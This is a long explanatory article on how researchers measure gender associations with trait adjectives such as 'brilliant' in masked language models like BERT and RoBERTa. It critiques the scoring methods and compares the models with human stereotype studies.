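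Further training changed the scores a great deal. Bartl and colleagues swapped the genders of the people in 4,454 Wikipedia passages and trained BERT on the result for three rounds. The male lean of male jobs fell from 0.99 to 0.08, and the female lean of female jobs fell from 1.18 to 0.50. Evenly mixed jobs went from a male lean of 0.40 to a female lean of 0.13. A lean measured in standard BERT may therefore be a poor guide to an adapted version.

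In the study, the job "taper", a person who seals the joints in plasterboard, didn't follow the pattern of the other male jobs after the extra training, probably because the word usually means to narrow towards a point. Trait adjectives have the same problem. "Smart" can mean well dressed as well as intelligent, so a score for "she is smart" mixes the two meanings.

The other language was German, where the method didn't work. Female words scored about 2.1 and male words about 1.4 in all three groups of jobs, regardless of who held them. German job titles usually have separate masculine and feminine forms, so the title reveals the gender of the hidden word, and the score mostly measured grammar. English adjectives don't change with gender, so they are easier to study than those in many other languages.

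### The other words in the sentence

Most of Parra's adjective prompts included a job, and the job can affect the pronoun as much as the trait does. The result then depends on which words the researcher hides to get the prior. In another invented example, a model favours "he" by 8 to 1 in "___ is a brilliant engineer". With only the trait hidden, in "___ is a ___ engineer", it favours "he" by 10 to 1. Dividing 8 by 10 gives 0.8, a female lean for "brilliant". If the researcher hides "engineer" too, the ratio falls to 5 to 1, and dividing 8 by 5 gives 1.6, a male lean, because this calculation attributes the effect of "engineer" to "brilliant".

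To isolate the trait, everything else should stay visible in both versions of the sentence. Results also vary with the job and the template's wording, so scoring requires more than one template.

In *Unmasking the Mask*, Kaneko and Bollegala (2022) object more broadly to scores that depend on hiding a word. They argue that the visible words bring their own associations, and that hiding a word removes information the model would normally have. They add that many applications of these models, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, use only complete sentences.

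They found practical problems too. When many words could reasonably fill a gap, each gets a low probability. On StereoSet, a collection of sentences about stereotypes, the model's top prediction matched either of the two words under comparison only 2% to 3% of the time, so the score was usually a comparison of two unlikely words. Word frequency also affects the score. They tested this on another collection, CrowS-Pairs, by hiding every word in each sentence so that the model had no content to use. RoBERTa still gave the more stereotypical sentence the higher score in 65% of pairs about advantaged groups and 37% of pairs about disadvantaged groups. If frequency had no effect, both figures should have been close to 50%.

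The tested methods don't divide by a prior, but Kurita and colleagues' score does, so the point about frequency applies less to it. The other objections still apply.

Kaneko and Bollegala's alternative is all-unmasked likelihood (AUL). The model receives the complete sentence *S*, with nothing hidden, and gives a probability for the actual word at each position. AUL is the average of the logarithms:

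$$\text{AUL}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{|S|}\ln P(w_i \mid S)$$

|*S*| is the number of word pieces in the sentence. This may look like a test the model can't fail, since the answers are in front of it, but the network compresses its input and loses some detail. On CrowS-Pairs, BERT recovered 83% of the visible words and RoBERTa 99.5%. A variant called AULA gives more weight to words that receive more attention inside the network.

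The bias score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the stereotypical version has the higher AUL. An unbiased model would score 50%. On CrowS-Pairs, BERT scored 53% with AUL and 59% with the collection's own method, which hides words. The scores were 62% and 65% for RoBERTa, and 53% and 60% for ALBERT. A lower score isn't necessarily more accurate, so Kaneko and Bollegala also tested how well each method, applied to BERT, picked out the pairs that human annotators had judged to be biased. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, AULA did best at 0.71, which still leaves many disagreements with the annotators, followed by AUL at 0.68 and the two older methods at 0.57 and 0.45.

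AUL suits large collections of sentence pairs better than single adjectives. Comparing "He is a brilliant teacher" with "She is a brilliant teacher" brings back the male default, because each average includes the uncorrected probability of its pronoun. One could subtract the same comparison for another adjective, such as "reliable", but this would show only how the two traits differ. RoBERTa also recovers nearly every visible word, so its scores probably depend on small differences between probabilities close to 1.

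### Swapping gender in real sentences

Another of Kaneko and Bollegala's complaints is that templates don't reflect how people use words. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, avoided templates by changing the gender of people in real Spanish sentences. Their method works like this:

1. Find a sentence with a noun for a person and an adjective that describes it. In "El programador talentoso escribió el código" ("The talented programmer wrote the code"), the programmer is a man.
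2. Change the noun to the other gender, along with every word that has to agree with it. This gives "La programadora talentosa escribió el código", where the programmer is a woman.
3. Hide the adjective in both versions and record the probability of each adjective on a list of 30. For adjectives with two forms, such as "hermoso" and "hermosa" (beautiful), add the probabilities of both.
4. Take the logarithm of the masculine probability divided by the feminine one, and find the median over all the sentences.

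$$\text{lean}(a) = \text{median}\left[\ln\frac{P(a\mid\text{masculine version})}{P(a\mid\text{feminine version})}\right]$$

The study used the base version of XLM-RoBERTa. Parra found that "brilliant" leaned male in English in the same multilingual model family. "Racional" (rational) leaned masculine and "hermoso/hermosa" (beautiful) leaned feminine. The list also includes "inteligente" and "excelente" but not "brillante", so the study can't confirm or contradict Parra's result.

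This design hides the adjective rather than the pronoun, so it measures P(adjective | gender) directly and needs no correction for the male default. It also compares each sentence with its own altered copy, so differences in subject matter can't explain the result. They easily could in a simple comparison of sentences about men with sentences about women. In the main portions of the two text collections, masculine nouns for people outnumbered feminine ones by more than four to one, and the two may well occur in different kinds of sentence.

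Amini and colleagues measured the average effect of changing gender on BERT's internal representation of the noun. The effect was similar in both collections of real text, but quite different in 2,740 pairs of translated template sentences. They didn't repeat this comparison for adjective probabilities, so it gives reason to be cautious about templates but doesn't prove that template scores for traits are wrong.

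A native speaker checked 50 sentences in which the gender had been swapped and accepted 76% of them. Some swaps produce grammatical Spanish but describe something impossible, such as a man giving birth to six babies. Using the median limits the effect of such cases, but it can also hide real variation. An adjective that leans strongly masculine for half the nouns and strongly feminine for the other half could have a median near zero.

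Swapping the gender of a Spanish noun such as "programadora" changes both its grammatical gender and the gender of the person it refers to. Amini and colleagues warn that most of their analysis concerns grammatical gender rather than social bias. For "racional" and "hermoso", the direction of the lean matches a familiar stereotype, which makes a social explanation likely, but the method can't separate social bias from the effect of grammatical gender.

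### Whether the model uses the gender cue

Hiding the adjective works only if the model uses the word that indicates gender. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, tested this in Dutch, with jobs instead of traits. They trained a BERT model from scratch on 508 books, about 26 million words. At each checkpoint saved during training, they trained a simple classifier to tell male from female using the model's internal representations of clearly gendered words, such as the Dutch for "father" and "mother". By about the 20th of 100 passes through the text, the classifier was right roughly 92% of the time.

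The classifier produced a line running from female to male through the model's representations. Sentences such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter" ("The woman is a plumber"), 5,148 in all, were then built to check whether the job word fell on the female or male side. If the model had fully taken the context into account, "plumber" should have fallen on the female side in this sentence.

The job word matched the gender of the subject in 82.5% of sentences that fitted the stereotype and 43.7% of those that went against it. When a woman had a job mostly done by men, the match rate was 83% if the job word had a feminine ending, as in "directrice", and only 9% if it had the general form, "directeur".

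Accuracy figures like these have the same weakness as a raw ratio, because they record which side a word falls on rather than how much the subject moved it. But the published numbers allow a better comparison. For general job words, this table gives the share that fell on the male side, calculated from the accuracies:

| Job | Subject is a man | Subject is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly done by men | 93% | 91% |
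| Mostly done by women | 40% | 40% |

Changing the subject from a man to a woman made almost no difference. This supports Klein and colleagues' conclusion more strongly than the gap between 82.5% and 43.7% does, because a model that made some use of the subject could also produce that gap. The subject may still have shifted words' scores by amounts too small to move them across the line. The line's position is also slightly uncertain, because the classifier's boundary includes a constant that the formula for scoring job words leaves out.

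RoBERTa may not ignore pronouns to the same extent. The Dutch model was trained on less than 1% as much text as the original BERT, the sentences were very short, and the study examined internal representations of jobs rather than the probabilities of adjectives. Dutch speakers also use the general job words for both sexes, which weakens their connection with the subject.

Still, the result suggests another explanation for the large overlap between BERT's adjectives for "he" and "she" in Parra's test. BERT may associate those traits equally with men and women, or the pronoun may have little effect on what it predicts in a short sentence about work. Adding words whose gender isn't in doubt to the test would help distinguish these explanations. If "pregnant" is hardly more probable after "she" than after "he" in a given template, then an even result for "brilliant" in that template is very weak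 evidence that BERT associates the word equally with men and women.

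## Testing many trait words at once across seven models

Parra drew conclusions about trait adjectives from ten sentences per gender. In April 2025, Shrestha and colleagues published a much larger test of seven masked models: the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, plus DistilBERT. They used roughly 9,000 to 23,000 sentences for each group of related traits, and a statistical model meant to separate gender bias from the effects of particular sentences.

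Because of this scale, the paper reports only averages for groups of adjectives and gives no separate results for individual words. None of the groups includes "brilliant", "smart" or "great".

### The words and the sentences

The adjectives come from two schemes in psychology. The first four rows of this table are the dimensions of the character scheme, and the other five are the dimensions of the personality scheme.

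| Dimension | Words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 13 | compassionate, friendly, sensitive |
| Order | 17 | careful, obedient, tidy |
| Resourcefulness | 10 | confident, intelligent, sagacious |
| Serenity | 7 | forgiving, meek, patient |
| Extroversion | 7 | adventurous, bold, talkative |
| Agreeableness | 7 | generous, kind, warm |
| Conscientiousness | 7 | hardworking, practical, thorough |
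| Emotional stability | 7 | calm, relaxed, unemotional |
| Openness | 7 | analytical, creative, intelligent |

To find natural templates, Shrestha and colleagues collected sentences from Wikipedia and a collection of books, and had GPT-4 write more. They kept sentences of up to 15 words in which "he" or "she" came before a trait word, looked for recurring grammatical patterns and reviewed the candidates by hand. That left six templates, shown here with "cautious":

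- "my father is a cautious person"
- "my mother is cautious"
- "my father possesses a cautious personality"
- "she is known for her cautious personality"
- "people admire him because of his cautious personality"
- "the woman's cautious personality is valued at her work"

Each template was tested with 94 pairs of gendered words. Some are everyday pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "father" and "mother", and others are less common, such as "czar" and "czarina" or "enchanter" and "enchantress". The words in a few pairs differ in more than gender. For instance, a governor runs a state, while a governess teaches a family's children.

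The researchers scored each sentence using Kurita and colleagues' association score, which compares a gendered word's probability with the trait visible and with the trait hidden. They also hid any "his" or "her" in a template so that the model couldn't use it to predict the gendered word. They put all the text in lower case, which avoids the possible mismatch between "He" and "he" in Parra's study. However, a sentence that starts with a lowercase letter is less natural for RoBERTa, which distinguishes between upper and lower case.

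### Separating gender from everything else

Association scores vary for many reasons. One template may give high scores whoever the sentence is about, and so may one adjective. Shrestha and colleagues handled this with a mixed-effects model, a type of regression that separates the effect of interest from variation between the particular items a researcher happened to pick:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{male} + u_{\text{template}} + v_{\text{word}} + \varepsilon$$

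The variable "male" is 1 for a male word and 0 for a female one. The terms *u* and *v* raise or lower the scores for each template and each trait word, respectively, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. The model treats the six templates and the listed adjectives as samples from larger sets, because the aim is to learn about "serenity" in general, not just about seven particular words.

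The bias score, β₁, is the average gap between male and female words after accounting for the other terms. A positive score is a male lean, which the paper calls bias against females, and a negative score is a female lean. On the natural-log scale, a bias score of 1 means that a visible trait word raises male words about 2.7 times as much as female ones. "Against" is a loaded word for some traits, since linking "meek" with women isn't obviously unfair to men.

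Sentences also count for more if the model finds them natural. The measure is pseudo-perplexity, which comes from hiding each of a sentence's *N* words in turn and recording the probability of the word that was there:

$$\text{PPPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(w_i \mid \text{the other words})\right)$$

A pseudo-perplexity of 1 would mean that the model predicted every word with certainty, and 10 would mean that on average it was as unsure as if choosing among ten equally likely words. For the large BERT, "She is a considerate person" has a pseudo-perplexity of 1.8 and "She is a concerned person" has 13.8. Each sentence's weight is 1 divided by its pseudo-perplexity, so the first sentence counts nearly eight times as much as the second.

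The weighting keeps odd sentences about enchantresses from outweighing ordinary ones. But the gendered word is one of the words hidden when calculating the weight, so its probability affects both the weight and the association score. This overlap could distort the comparison if it affects male and female words differently.

### R-squared and the threshold for bias

With thousands of sentences, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. Shrestha and colleagues therefore also report R², the share of the variation in scores that gender explains. If every male word had one score and every female word another, R² would be 1. They call a value from 0.01 up to 0.09 small, 0.09 to 0.25 medium, and 0.25 to 0.64 large. They count a model as unbiased on a dimension if the gap isn't significant or if R² is below 0.01.

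These R² values convert roughly to A, the effect size in Parra's pronoun test. If the two groups are the same size and have bell-shaped scores, an R² of 0.01 means that a random score from the higher-scoring group is higher than a random score from the other group about 56% of the time. For an R² of 0.127, the highest for any trait dimension in the comparison of men and women, the figure is about 70%.

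As a check, the researchers reran Bartl and colleagues' test of BERT on occupations. The bias scores were 1.00 for male jobs, −0.83 for female jobs and 0.41 for evenly mixed ones. These were close to the original results, except for a weaker female lean. Gender explained 50%, 24% and 13% of the variation, respectively. The researchers also repeated Limisiewicz and Mareček's test of 104 nouns for people, such as "chef" and "victim", and found a male lean of 0.40 but an R² of 0.06.

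### Results for men and women

In this table, † marks a small effect and ‡ a medium one. Unmarked scores are below the threshold for bias.

| Dimension | BERT base | BERT large | RoBERTa base | RoBERTa large | ALBERT base | ALBERT large | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | −0.36† | 0.99† | −0.19 | −0.70† | −0.19 | −0.30 | −0.37† |
| Order | −0.08 | 0.69† | 0.12 | −0.30† | −0.06 | −0.41 | −0.07 |
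| Resourcefulness | −0.30 | 0.86† | −0.20 | −0.74† | −0.15 | −0.24 | −0.22† |
| Serenity | −0.33 | 0.47† | −0.43† | −1.08‡ | −0.47 | −0.35 | −0.36† |
| Extroversion | −0.28 | 0.71† | −0.39† | −0.86‡ | −0.26 | −0.38 | −0.25† |
| Agreeableness | −0.16 | 0.61† | −0.21 | −0.77† | −0.16 | −0.36 | −0.05 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.20 | 0.64† | 0.54† | −0.77† | 0.05 | −0.23 | −0.23† |
| Emotional stability | −0.18 | 1.01† | −0.08 | −0.26 | −0.21 | −0.56 | −0.21† |
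| Openness | −0.27 | 0.35 | 0.15 | −0.61† | −0.20 | 0.12 | −0.16 |

Only 26 of the 63 results count as bias, and two of those are medium-sized, both in RoBERTa-large. Significance alone would have suggested much more bias. In the three base versions and DistilBERT, 29 of 36 scores were significant at the 5% level and two more were marginally significant, but only ten had an R² of at least 0.01.

In BERT-base, gender explains half the variation in scores for male jobs, but about 1% at most for any group of traits. The two tests aren't quite comparable, because the occupation test used 18 words or phrases for people, while the trait test used 94 pairs, including rare words that add variation unrelated to gender. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that the model associates gender much more weakly with traits than with jobs.

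The two large models with clear leans are BERT-large, which leans male on all nine dimensions, and RoBERTa-large, which leans female on all nine. These patterns more likely come from a general tilt that affects any trait word, like the one in Kurita and colleagues' results for BERT, than from each model separately learning to associate tidiness, talkativeness, kindness and calm with the same gender.

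Comparing each dimension with the model's own average removes any such tilt. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026), which measures gender associations in 12 models by a different method, also compares scores within each model, because the models differ in scale. BERT-large's average score is 0.70 and RoBERTa-large's is −0.68. Relative to those averages, the two models are more alike than their raw scores suggest. Emotional stability is on the male side in both, by 0.31 and 0.42, and serenity is on the female side, by 0.23 and 0.40. However, the other dimensions show no such agreement, and nine averages are too few to support a firm conclusion.

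### ALBERT and model size

Shrestha and colleagues' threshold leads them to describe both versions of ALBERT as unbiased between men and women, but the scores aren't especially close to zero. ALBERT-large scores −0.56 on emotional stability, a female lean by a factor of about 1.75, while DistilBERT scores only −0.21 and counts as biased.

This is because R² compares the gender gap with all the other variation. ALBERT's scores must vary a lot from sentence to sentence, so gender explains almost none of the total. R² is a sensible measure for someone who runs one sentence through the model, because gender would hardly help to predict the result. But if someone averaged over thousands of job applications, the random variation would mostly cancel out and the gap would remain.

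Bias also rose with the number of parameters. ALBERT-base, the smallest model, was the least biased, and RoBERTa-large, the largest, was the most biased. Only DistilBERT and BERT-base were out of order. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that larger networks may pick up more complex patterns, but say they can't show from their data that size is the cause. The models also differ in design and training text. Size can't explain the direction of the bias either, since BERT-base leans slightly female and BERT-large leans male.

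### The words closest to "brilliant" and "smart"

Openness is the dimension nearest to intellect. Its seven words are "analytical", "creative", "curious", "imaginative", "intelligent", "reflective" and "sophisticated". Only RoBERTa-large has a meaningful gender lean on these words. Its score of −0.61 means they favour women by a factor of about 1.8. BERT-large scores 0.35, just short of the threshold for a meaningful lean, and the other five models score between −0.27 and 0.15.

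"Intelligent" is also one of the ten words for resourcefulness, along with "sagacious" and less intellectual traits such as "courageous" and "zealous". The pattern for resourcefulness is similar but stronger, at −0.74 in RoBERTa-large and 0.86 in BERT-large.

RoBERTa-large's female lean on intellect fits Parra's finding that RoBERTa gave "brilliant" more often to women, but RoBERTa-base's slightly male score for openness does not. Neither result is strong evidence about "brilliant" itself, because the mixed-effects model treats differences between words as random variation, and a comparison of "brilliant", "great" and "smart" depends on those differences. If "analytical" leaned strongly male and "creative" strongly female, the score for openness could still be close to zero.

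### Adding negative traits

The main test used only positive traits. A female lean on these could mean that RoBERTa-large links women with good qualities, or with any description of character. To find out which, Shrestha and colleagues paired each trait with an opposite, such as "kind" with "unkind", and reversed the sign of the scores for the negative words. They left out the templates about admiring and valuing someone, which don't suit negative traits.

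Suppose a model scores −0.7 for both "kind" and "unkind". Reversing the second score gives +0.7, so the average is zero. If the model instead linked women with kindness and men with unkindness, the scores would be −0.7 and +0.7, and the average after reversal would be −0.7. A gender lean therefore remains after this test only if it differs between good and bad qualities.

| Dimension (RoBERTa-large) | Positive traits only | Positive and negative |
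|---|---|---|
| Serenity | −1.00 | −0.08 |
| Extroversion | −0.76 | −0.07 |
| Resourcefulness | −0.75 | −0.40 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.70 | −0.24 |
| Agreeableness | −0.70 | −0.01 |
| Openness | −0.54 | −0.07 |
| Empathy | −0.52 | −0.08 |
| Order | −0.23 | 0.10 |
| Emotional stability | −0.17 | 0.19 |

Only resourcefulness still showed a gender bias large enough to count. Shrestha and colleagues attribute this to how the sentences were weighted. In the dimensions where the bias disappeared, sentences with negative traits had 43% to 91% lower perplexity than those with positive traits, so they dominated the result. For resourcefulness, the positive sentences had 53% lower perplexity. The researchers note that news made up half of RoBERTa's training text and that negative content is more common in news.

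This explains how much the negative words counted but not which way they leaned. The totals came out near zero, so the negative words must have either leaned female themselves or hardly leaned at all. Either way, RoBERTa-large does not associate women with virtue and men with vice. The remaining score for resourcefulness is more interesting, because the opposites in that group include "stupid", "weak", "cowardly" and "foolish". But a single dimension that mixes intelligence with courage and persistence is weak evidence for a claim about intellect.

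Some of the opposites are also questionable, and reversing the sign for a word that isn't really negative weakens the test. "Genial" appears as a negative trait, presumably as the opposite of "austere". "Conservative" is a positive word for order and a negative one for empathy, while "liberal" is the reverse. "Assertive" counts in favour of extroversion and against serenity.

### The word "personality"

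Four of the six templates contain the word "personality". Shrestha and colleagues included it to steer the models toward the right meaning, so that "clean", for example, would be less likely to mean "washed". In BERT-large it made an enormous difference:

| Dimension (BERT-large) | Without "personality" | With "personality" |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 2.49 | 0.07 |
| Order | 1.58 | 0.14 |
| Resourcefulness | 2.06 | 0.17 |
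| Serenity | 1.95 | −0.32 |
| Extroversion | 1.60 | 0.33 |
| Agreeableness | 1.74 | 0.01 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| Emotional stability | 2.50 | 0.28 |
| Openness | 1.69 | −0.22 |

In templates without the word "personality", words for emotional stability favour men by a factor of about 12. In templates with it, the factor is 1.3, and the effect is too small to count as bias on any of the nine dimensions. The overall score of 1.01 reflects neither result because it is close to a simple average across the templates. Two templates without the word, at 2.50, and four with it, at 0.28, average 1.02. If four templates had left the word out and two had included it, the same model would have scored about 1.76.

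One possible explanation, which the study doesn't test, is that the two kinds of template have different baselines. When the trait is hidden, many kinds of word could fill the gap in "my father is ___", as in Kurita and colleagues' templates, but almost nothing except a personality adjective fits "my father possesses a ___ personality". The first baseline therefore compares "calm" with everything that might be said of a person, while the second compares it mainly with other personality traits. If BERT-large gives personality adjectives as a class a male lean, that lean would appear only against the first baseline. This would also explain why all nine dimensions lean male in the templates without the word "personality".

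The statistical model also assumes that the difference between the genders is the same in every template, which the table shows is false. Its template term only allows scores for both genders to be higher in one template than in another. The model therefore treats thousands of sentences as separate evidence about gender, even though only six templates can show whether a lean would carry over to a new one. As a result, the significance tests probably overstate the strength of the evidence. Letting the gender gap vary by template and by trait word would give a more realistic margin of error.

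The bias scores also depended on the choice of gendered words. When seven common pairs, such as "son" and "daughter", replaced the full set of 94, BERT-large's score fell from 0.99 to 0.39 for empathy and from 1.01 to 0.28 for emotional stability. Its scores for serenity and extroversion dropped to about 0.1. Taken alone, these scores suggest a much weaker lean, but Shrestha and colleagues call the results only slightly sensitive to the choice of words because the effect sizes, measured by R², stayed small or rose a little.

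### Common and uncommon phrasings

To see where the lean came from, the researchers sorted most of RoBERTa-large's 9,066 sentences about conscientiousness by pseudo-perplexity, in five-point bands from 0 to 100. The lean was significant in all four bands below 20 but rarely in the higher ones. The average score in the lowest four bands was −0.95, compared with −0.77 for the full set.

They conclude that gender bias shows mainly in the most common ways of expressing a trait. If so, a template that produces awkward sentences could miss a lean that appears in ordinary writing. However, the low bands contained more sentences, and a gap of the same size is easier to detect in a larger group, so counting the significant bands exaggerates the contrast between low and high bands. The scores in the high bands would be better evidence, but the published graph leaves out any that weren't significant.

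### Neopronouns

Shrestha and colleagues also compared male and female words with five neopronouns ("co", "vi", "xe", "cy" and "ze"), which are coined alternatives to "he" and "she". The models ranked differently than they had in the male-female comparison. ALBERT-base, which counted as unbiased between men and women, had gaps of 7.4 to 8.5 between male words and neopronouns, and slightly larger gaps between female words and neopronouns. On this scale, a gap of 8 is a factor of about 3,000. ALBERT-large had gaps of roughly 2.5 to 4.3. The effects were medium for most dimensions in ALBERT-base and mostly small in ALBERT-large, so the smaller ALBERT model was more biased.

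In the other models, the effects were mostly small or negligible. RoBERTa-large, which showed the most bias between men and women, had one medium effect, a stronger association of serenity with female words than with neopronouns.

The researchers suggest that text from 2019 or earlier contained too few examples of non-binary people for the models to learn from. That is plausible, but a factor of 3,000 seems too large to be explained mainly by traits such as patience or tidiness. Most of the 94 gendered pairs are nouns, as in "my father", so the comparison is partly between nouns and pronouns. Comparing neopronouns only with "he" and "she" would remove this problem, but a model may still split an unfamiliar pronoun into fragments, and the score then multiplies the fragments' probabilities.

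### Llama 3.1 and CrowS-Pairs

As a trial, the researchers ran the same sentences through Llama 3.1 8B, a generative model from 2024. It can't fill in blanks as a masked model does, so they used sentence loss, which is lower when a model assigns a sentence a higher probability. The differences in loss between sentences about men and women ranged from 0.04 to 0.09 and weren't significant on any dimension. Sentences with neopronouns had losses about 1.4 to 1.7 higher, a medium to large effect.

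Unlike the association score, sentence loss has no baseline with the trait hidden. A sentence with "xe" will have a high loss whatever adjective follows, because "xe" is rare, so the neopronoun result is weak evidence about traits. The result for men and women has the same weakness, since a general preference for one gender could cancel out an association with the trait. Other tests of generative models have found gender stereotypes. *EuroGEST* (2025), which covers 30 European languages, reports that six families of language models systematically encode at least 13 such stereotypes.

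Shrestha and colleagues also found no significant bias in RoBERTa-large on CrowS-Pairs, the sentence pairs that Kaneko and Bollegala used. They object that the usual measure, the percentage of pairs in which the model scores the stereotypical sentence higher, counts a tiny difference as much as a large one, so they compared average scores instead. By contrast, in *Measuring Social Biases in Masked Language Models by Proxy of Prediction Quality*, Zalkikar and Chandra used measures based on how well models predict hidden words and found "concerning social biases" in every masked model they tested.

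The objection is fair, but the replacement test is weak. The two sentences in a pair are nearly identical, while scores can vary widely between pairs. The mixed-effects model groups the sentences only by length and ignores which ones are paired, so variation between pairs can hide a small but consistent preference within them. RoBERTa-large preferred the stereotype in 58.8% of the 262 gender pairs. If each pair were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur only about one time in 200. The preference may well be too small to matter, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

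### Comparison with how people describe themselves

Psychologists have questionnaire data on men and women for the five personality dimensions. In the six studies that Shrestha and colleagues cite, women rate themselves higher than men do on agreeableness and on neuroticism, the opposite of emotional stability. Differences on the other three dimensions are small or absent.

RoBERTa-large matches the human pattern on agreeableness, with a female lean of 0.77, but BERT-large leans male by 0.61. BERT-large does match the human pattern on emotional stability, with a male lean of 1.01, although the effect is small in the model and medium-sized in people. Most of the other models are neutral on emotional stability, and DistilBERT leans slightly female.

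These matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because BERT-large leans male on everything and RoBERTa-large leans female, so each was bound to agree with any human difference in its own direction. Relative to its own average, each model does place emotional stability on the male side, as people do, but it places agreeableness only 0.09 on the female side. The researchers found too little human data on character traits to make a comparison.

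### How easily the lean disappears

Shrestha and colleagues removed most of RoBERTa-large's lean by training it for three rounds on the gender-swapped passages that Bartl and colleagues had used for BERT. The scores fell by 56% to 98%, and only serenity still counted as biased, though its score went from −1.08 to −0.39. An organisation that trains such a model further on its own documents could therefore end up with leans quite different from the published ones.

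*Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (Hossain, Haque and colleagues, 2025) reports similar reductions for occupations in the same four model families. In BERT-base, its measure of the gap between "he" and "she" fell from 1.27 to 0.08 after extra training on gender-balanced text. Klein and colleagues' 2026 Dutch test also used occupations. Shrestha and colleagues' trait results come from masked models trained on text from 2019 or earlier, and neither later study extends those results to newer models.

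## How people use these adjectives of men and women

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so a model's gender associations may come from writers' habits. Psychologists have found a widespread stereotype that links brilliance with men, but most of their evidence comes from reaction times and children's guesses. Fewer studies count the words people use for men and women, and those studies cover "brilliant" much better than "smart" or "great".

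### Children's guesses about who is smart

In *Gender stereotypes about intellectual ability emerge early and influence children's interests*, Bian, Leslie and Cimpian (2017) asked American children aged five to seven who was "really, really smart", a child's version of "brilliant". At five, girls chose their own sex as often as boys did, but at six they did so less often than boys and also began to avoid activities described as for "really, really smart" children.

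The Week's *Study finds that young girls believe being 'really, really smart' is a male trait* reports that six-year-old boys chose their own sex as brilliant 65% of the time and girls chose theirs 48% of the time. If every choice was between males and females, the girls picked males 52% of the time, close to an even split. So the girls mainly lacked the boys' preference for their own sex, rather than seeing brilliance as male. Averaged over both sexes, the children chose a male just under 59% of the time.

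Girls of all three ages were more likely than boys to say that their own sex got good grades. They evidently didn't treat good grades as a sign of brilliance.

### Reaction times

Adults may hide a stereotype or be unaware of it, so Storage, Charlesworth and colleagues (2020), in *Adults and children implicitly associate brilliance with men more than women*, used the Implicit Association Test, a sorting task done at speed. Zhao, Setoh and colleagues (2022), in *The acquisition of the gender‐brilliance stereotype*, adapted it for Singapore and describe how it works:

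1. Pictures and words appear on a screen one at a time. The pictures show men or women. The words refer either to brilliance ("genius", "brilliant" and "super-smart") or to a comparison trait such as "creative".
2. In half of the test, the participant presses one key for men and brilliance, and another for women and the comparison trait.
3. In the other half, women share a key with brilliance and men share one with the comparison trait.
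4. The researchers compare the average response times, *t*, in the two halves.

$$D = \frac{t_{\text{women with brilliance}} - t_{\text{men with brilliance}}}{\text{variability of the participant's response times}}$$

A positive *D* means that the participant was faster when men and brilliance shared a key.

Storage and colleagues ran 17 versions of the test in five studies, with 3,618 participants and six comparison traits. With "creative" as the comparison, American participants had an average *D* of 0.24 and an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.72. With "happy", the figures were 0.19 and 0.59. Cohen's *d* is the average score divided by how much people's scores vary, so it reflects how consistent the association is across people. If the scores are bell-shaped, a *d* of 0.72 means about 76% of people score above zero, and 0.59 means about 72%.

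New York University's press release, *Men more likely than women to be seen as brilliant* (2020), describes the stereotype as similar in strength to the implicit link between men and careers. That slightly overstates the stereotype's strength, since Zhao and colleagues cite a larger effect size, 1.10, for the career test.

The score also depends on the comparison trait. A positive *D* could come from linking men with brilliance, women with creativity, or both. Storage and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by comparing brilliance with six different traits. In five of the six comparisons, participants linked men with brilliance and women with the other trait, even when that trait was "funny", which people tend to associate with men. The exception was "strong", which participants linked with men more than they did brilliance.

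The test's main limitation for studying trait adjectives is that it groups "genius", "brilliant" and "super-smart" into one category, so "brilliant" has no separate score. *Who's brilliant* (Storage, 2018), a doctoral thesis covering six studies and 1,675 people, reports that participants also tended to associate the milder words "intelligent" and "smart" with men. This evidence suggests that people associate both "brilliant" and "smart" with men, though it is unclear how much the strength of the association differs.

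### What people say when asked

When asked directly, however, the same people disagreed that men are more brilliant than women, and in one of the 2020 studies they associated being "super smart" more with women, according to the university's release. Tessa Charlesworth, one of the researchers, said that "if anything, people explicitly say that they associate women with brilliance".

The release attributes this to reluctance to admit to stereotypes. That may be part of the reason, but some participants may have believed their answers. The World Economic Forum's *The more competent sex* (2019) describes a nationally representative analysis of American opinion from 1946 to 2018, which found that Americans no longer regard women as less competent than men on average. But Zhao and colleagues argue that while perceptions of women's general competence have moved toward equality, brilliance has remained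 a stereotypically male attribute.

Text could reflect either the views people state or the associations their reaction times suggest. A writer who thinks women are at least as brilliant as men may take care to describe them that way. But choosing an adjective for one person doesn't feel like stating a view about the sexes, so an association the writer would reject could still influence the choice. RoBERTa's female lean on "brilliant" therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with human opinion. It matches people's direct answers, while XLM-RoBERTa's male lean matches their reaction times, but neither match shows where the model got its lean.

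American print moved in a different direction from the polls. *School, Studying, and Smarts* (Boutyline, Arseniev-Koehler and Cornell, 2023) analysed 200 million words published between 1930 and 2009 using word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Over those 80 years, as women caught up with men in education and then overtook them, school and studying became more strongly associated with women. Intelligence became more strongly associated with men, and the two trends were almost exact mirror images. This resembles the children's view that girls get good grades but aren't especially brilliant.

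Words for a lack of intelligence also became more masculine, so the print record links men with intelligence in general, whether high or low. A model trained on such text might associate both "stupid" and "brilliant" with men. This is a good reason to test negative words alongside positive ones, as Shrestha and colleagues did.

### Age, country and race

The implicit association seems to grow during primary school. In 2017 and 2018, Zhao and colleagues tested 342 Chinese Singaporean children aged 8 to 12. The children's average *D* was 0.16, with an effect size of 0.50, and it was 0.04 higher for each additional year of age, which implies a score of about 0.08 at age eight. The predicted score at 13 was 0.27, close to the 0.25 that 332 adults averaged on the same test. The researchers didn't follow the same children over time, so differences between year groups could also have contributed.

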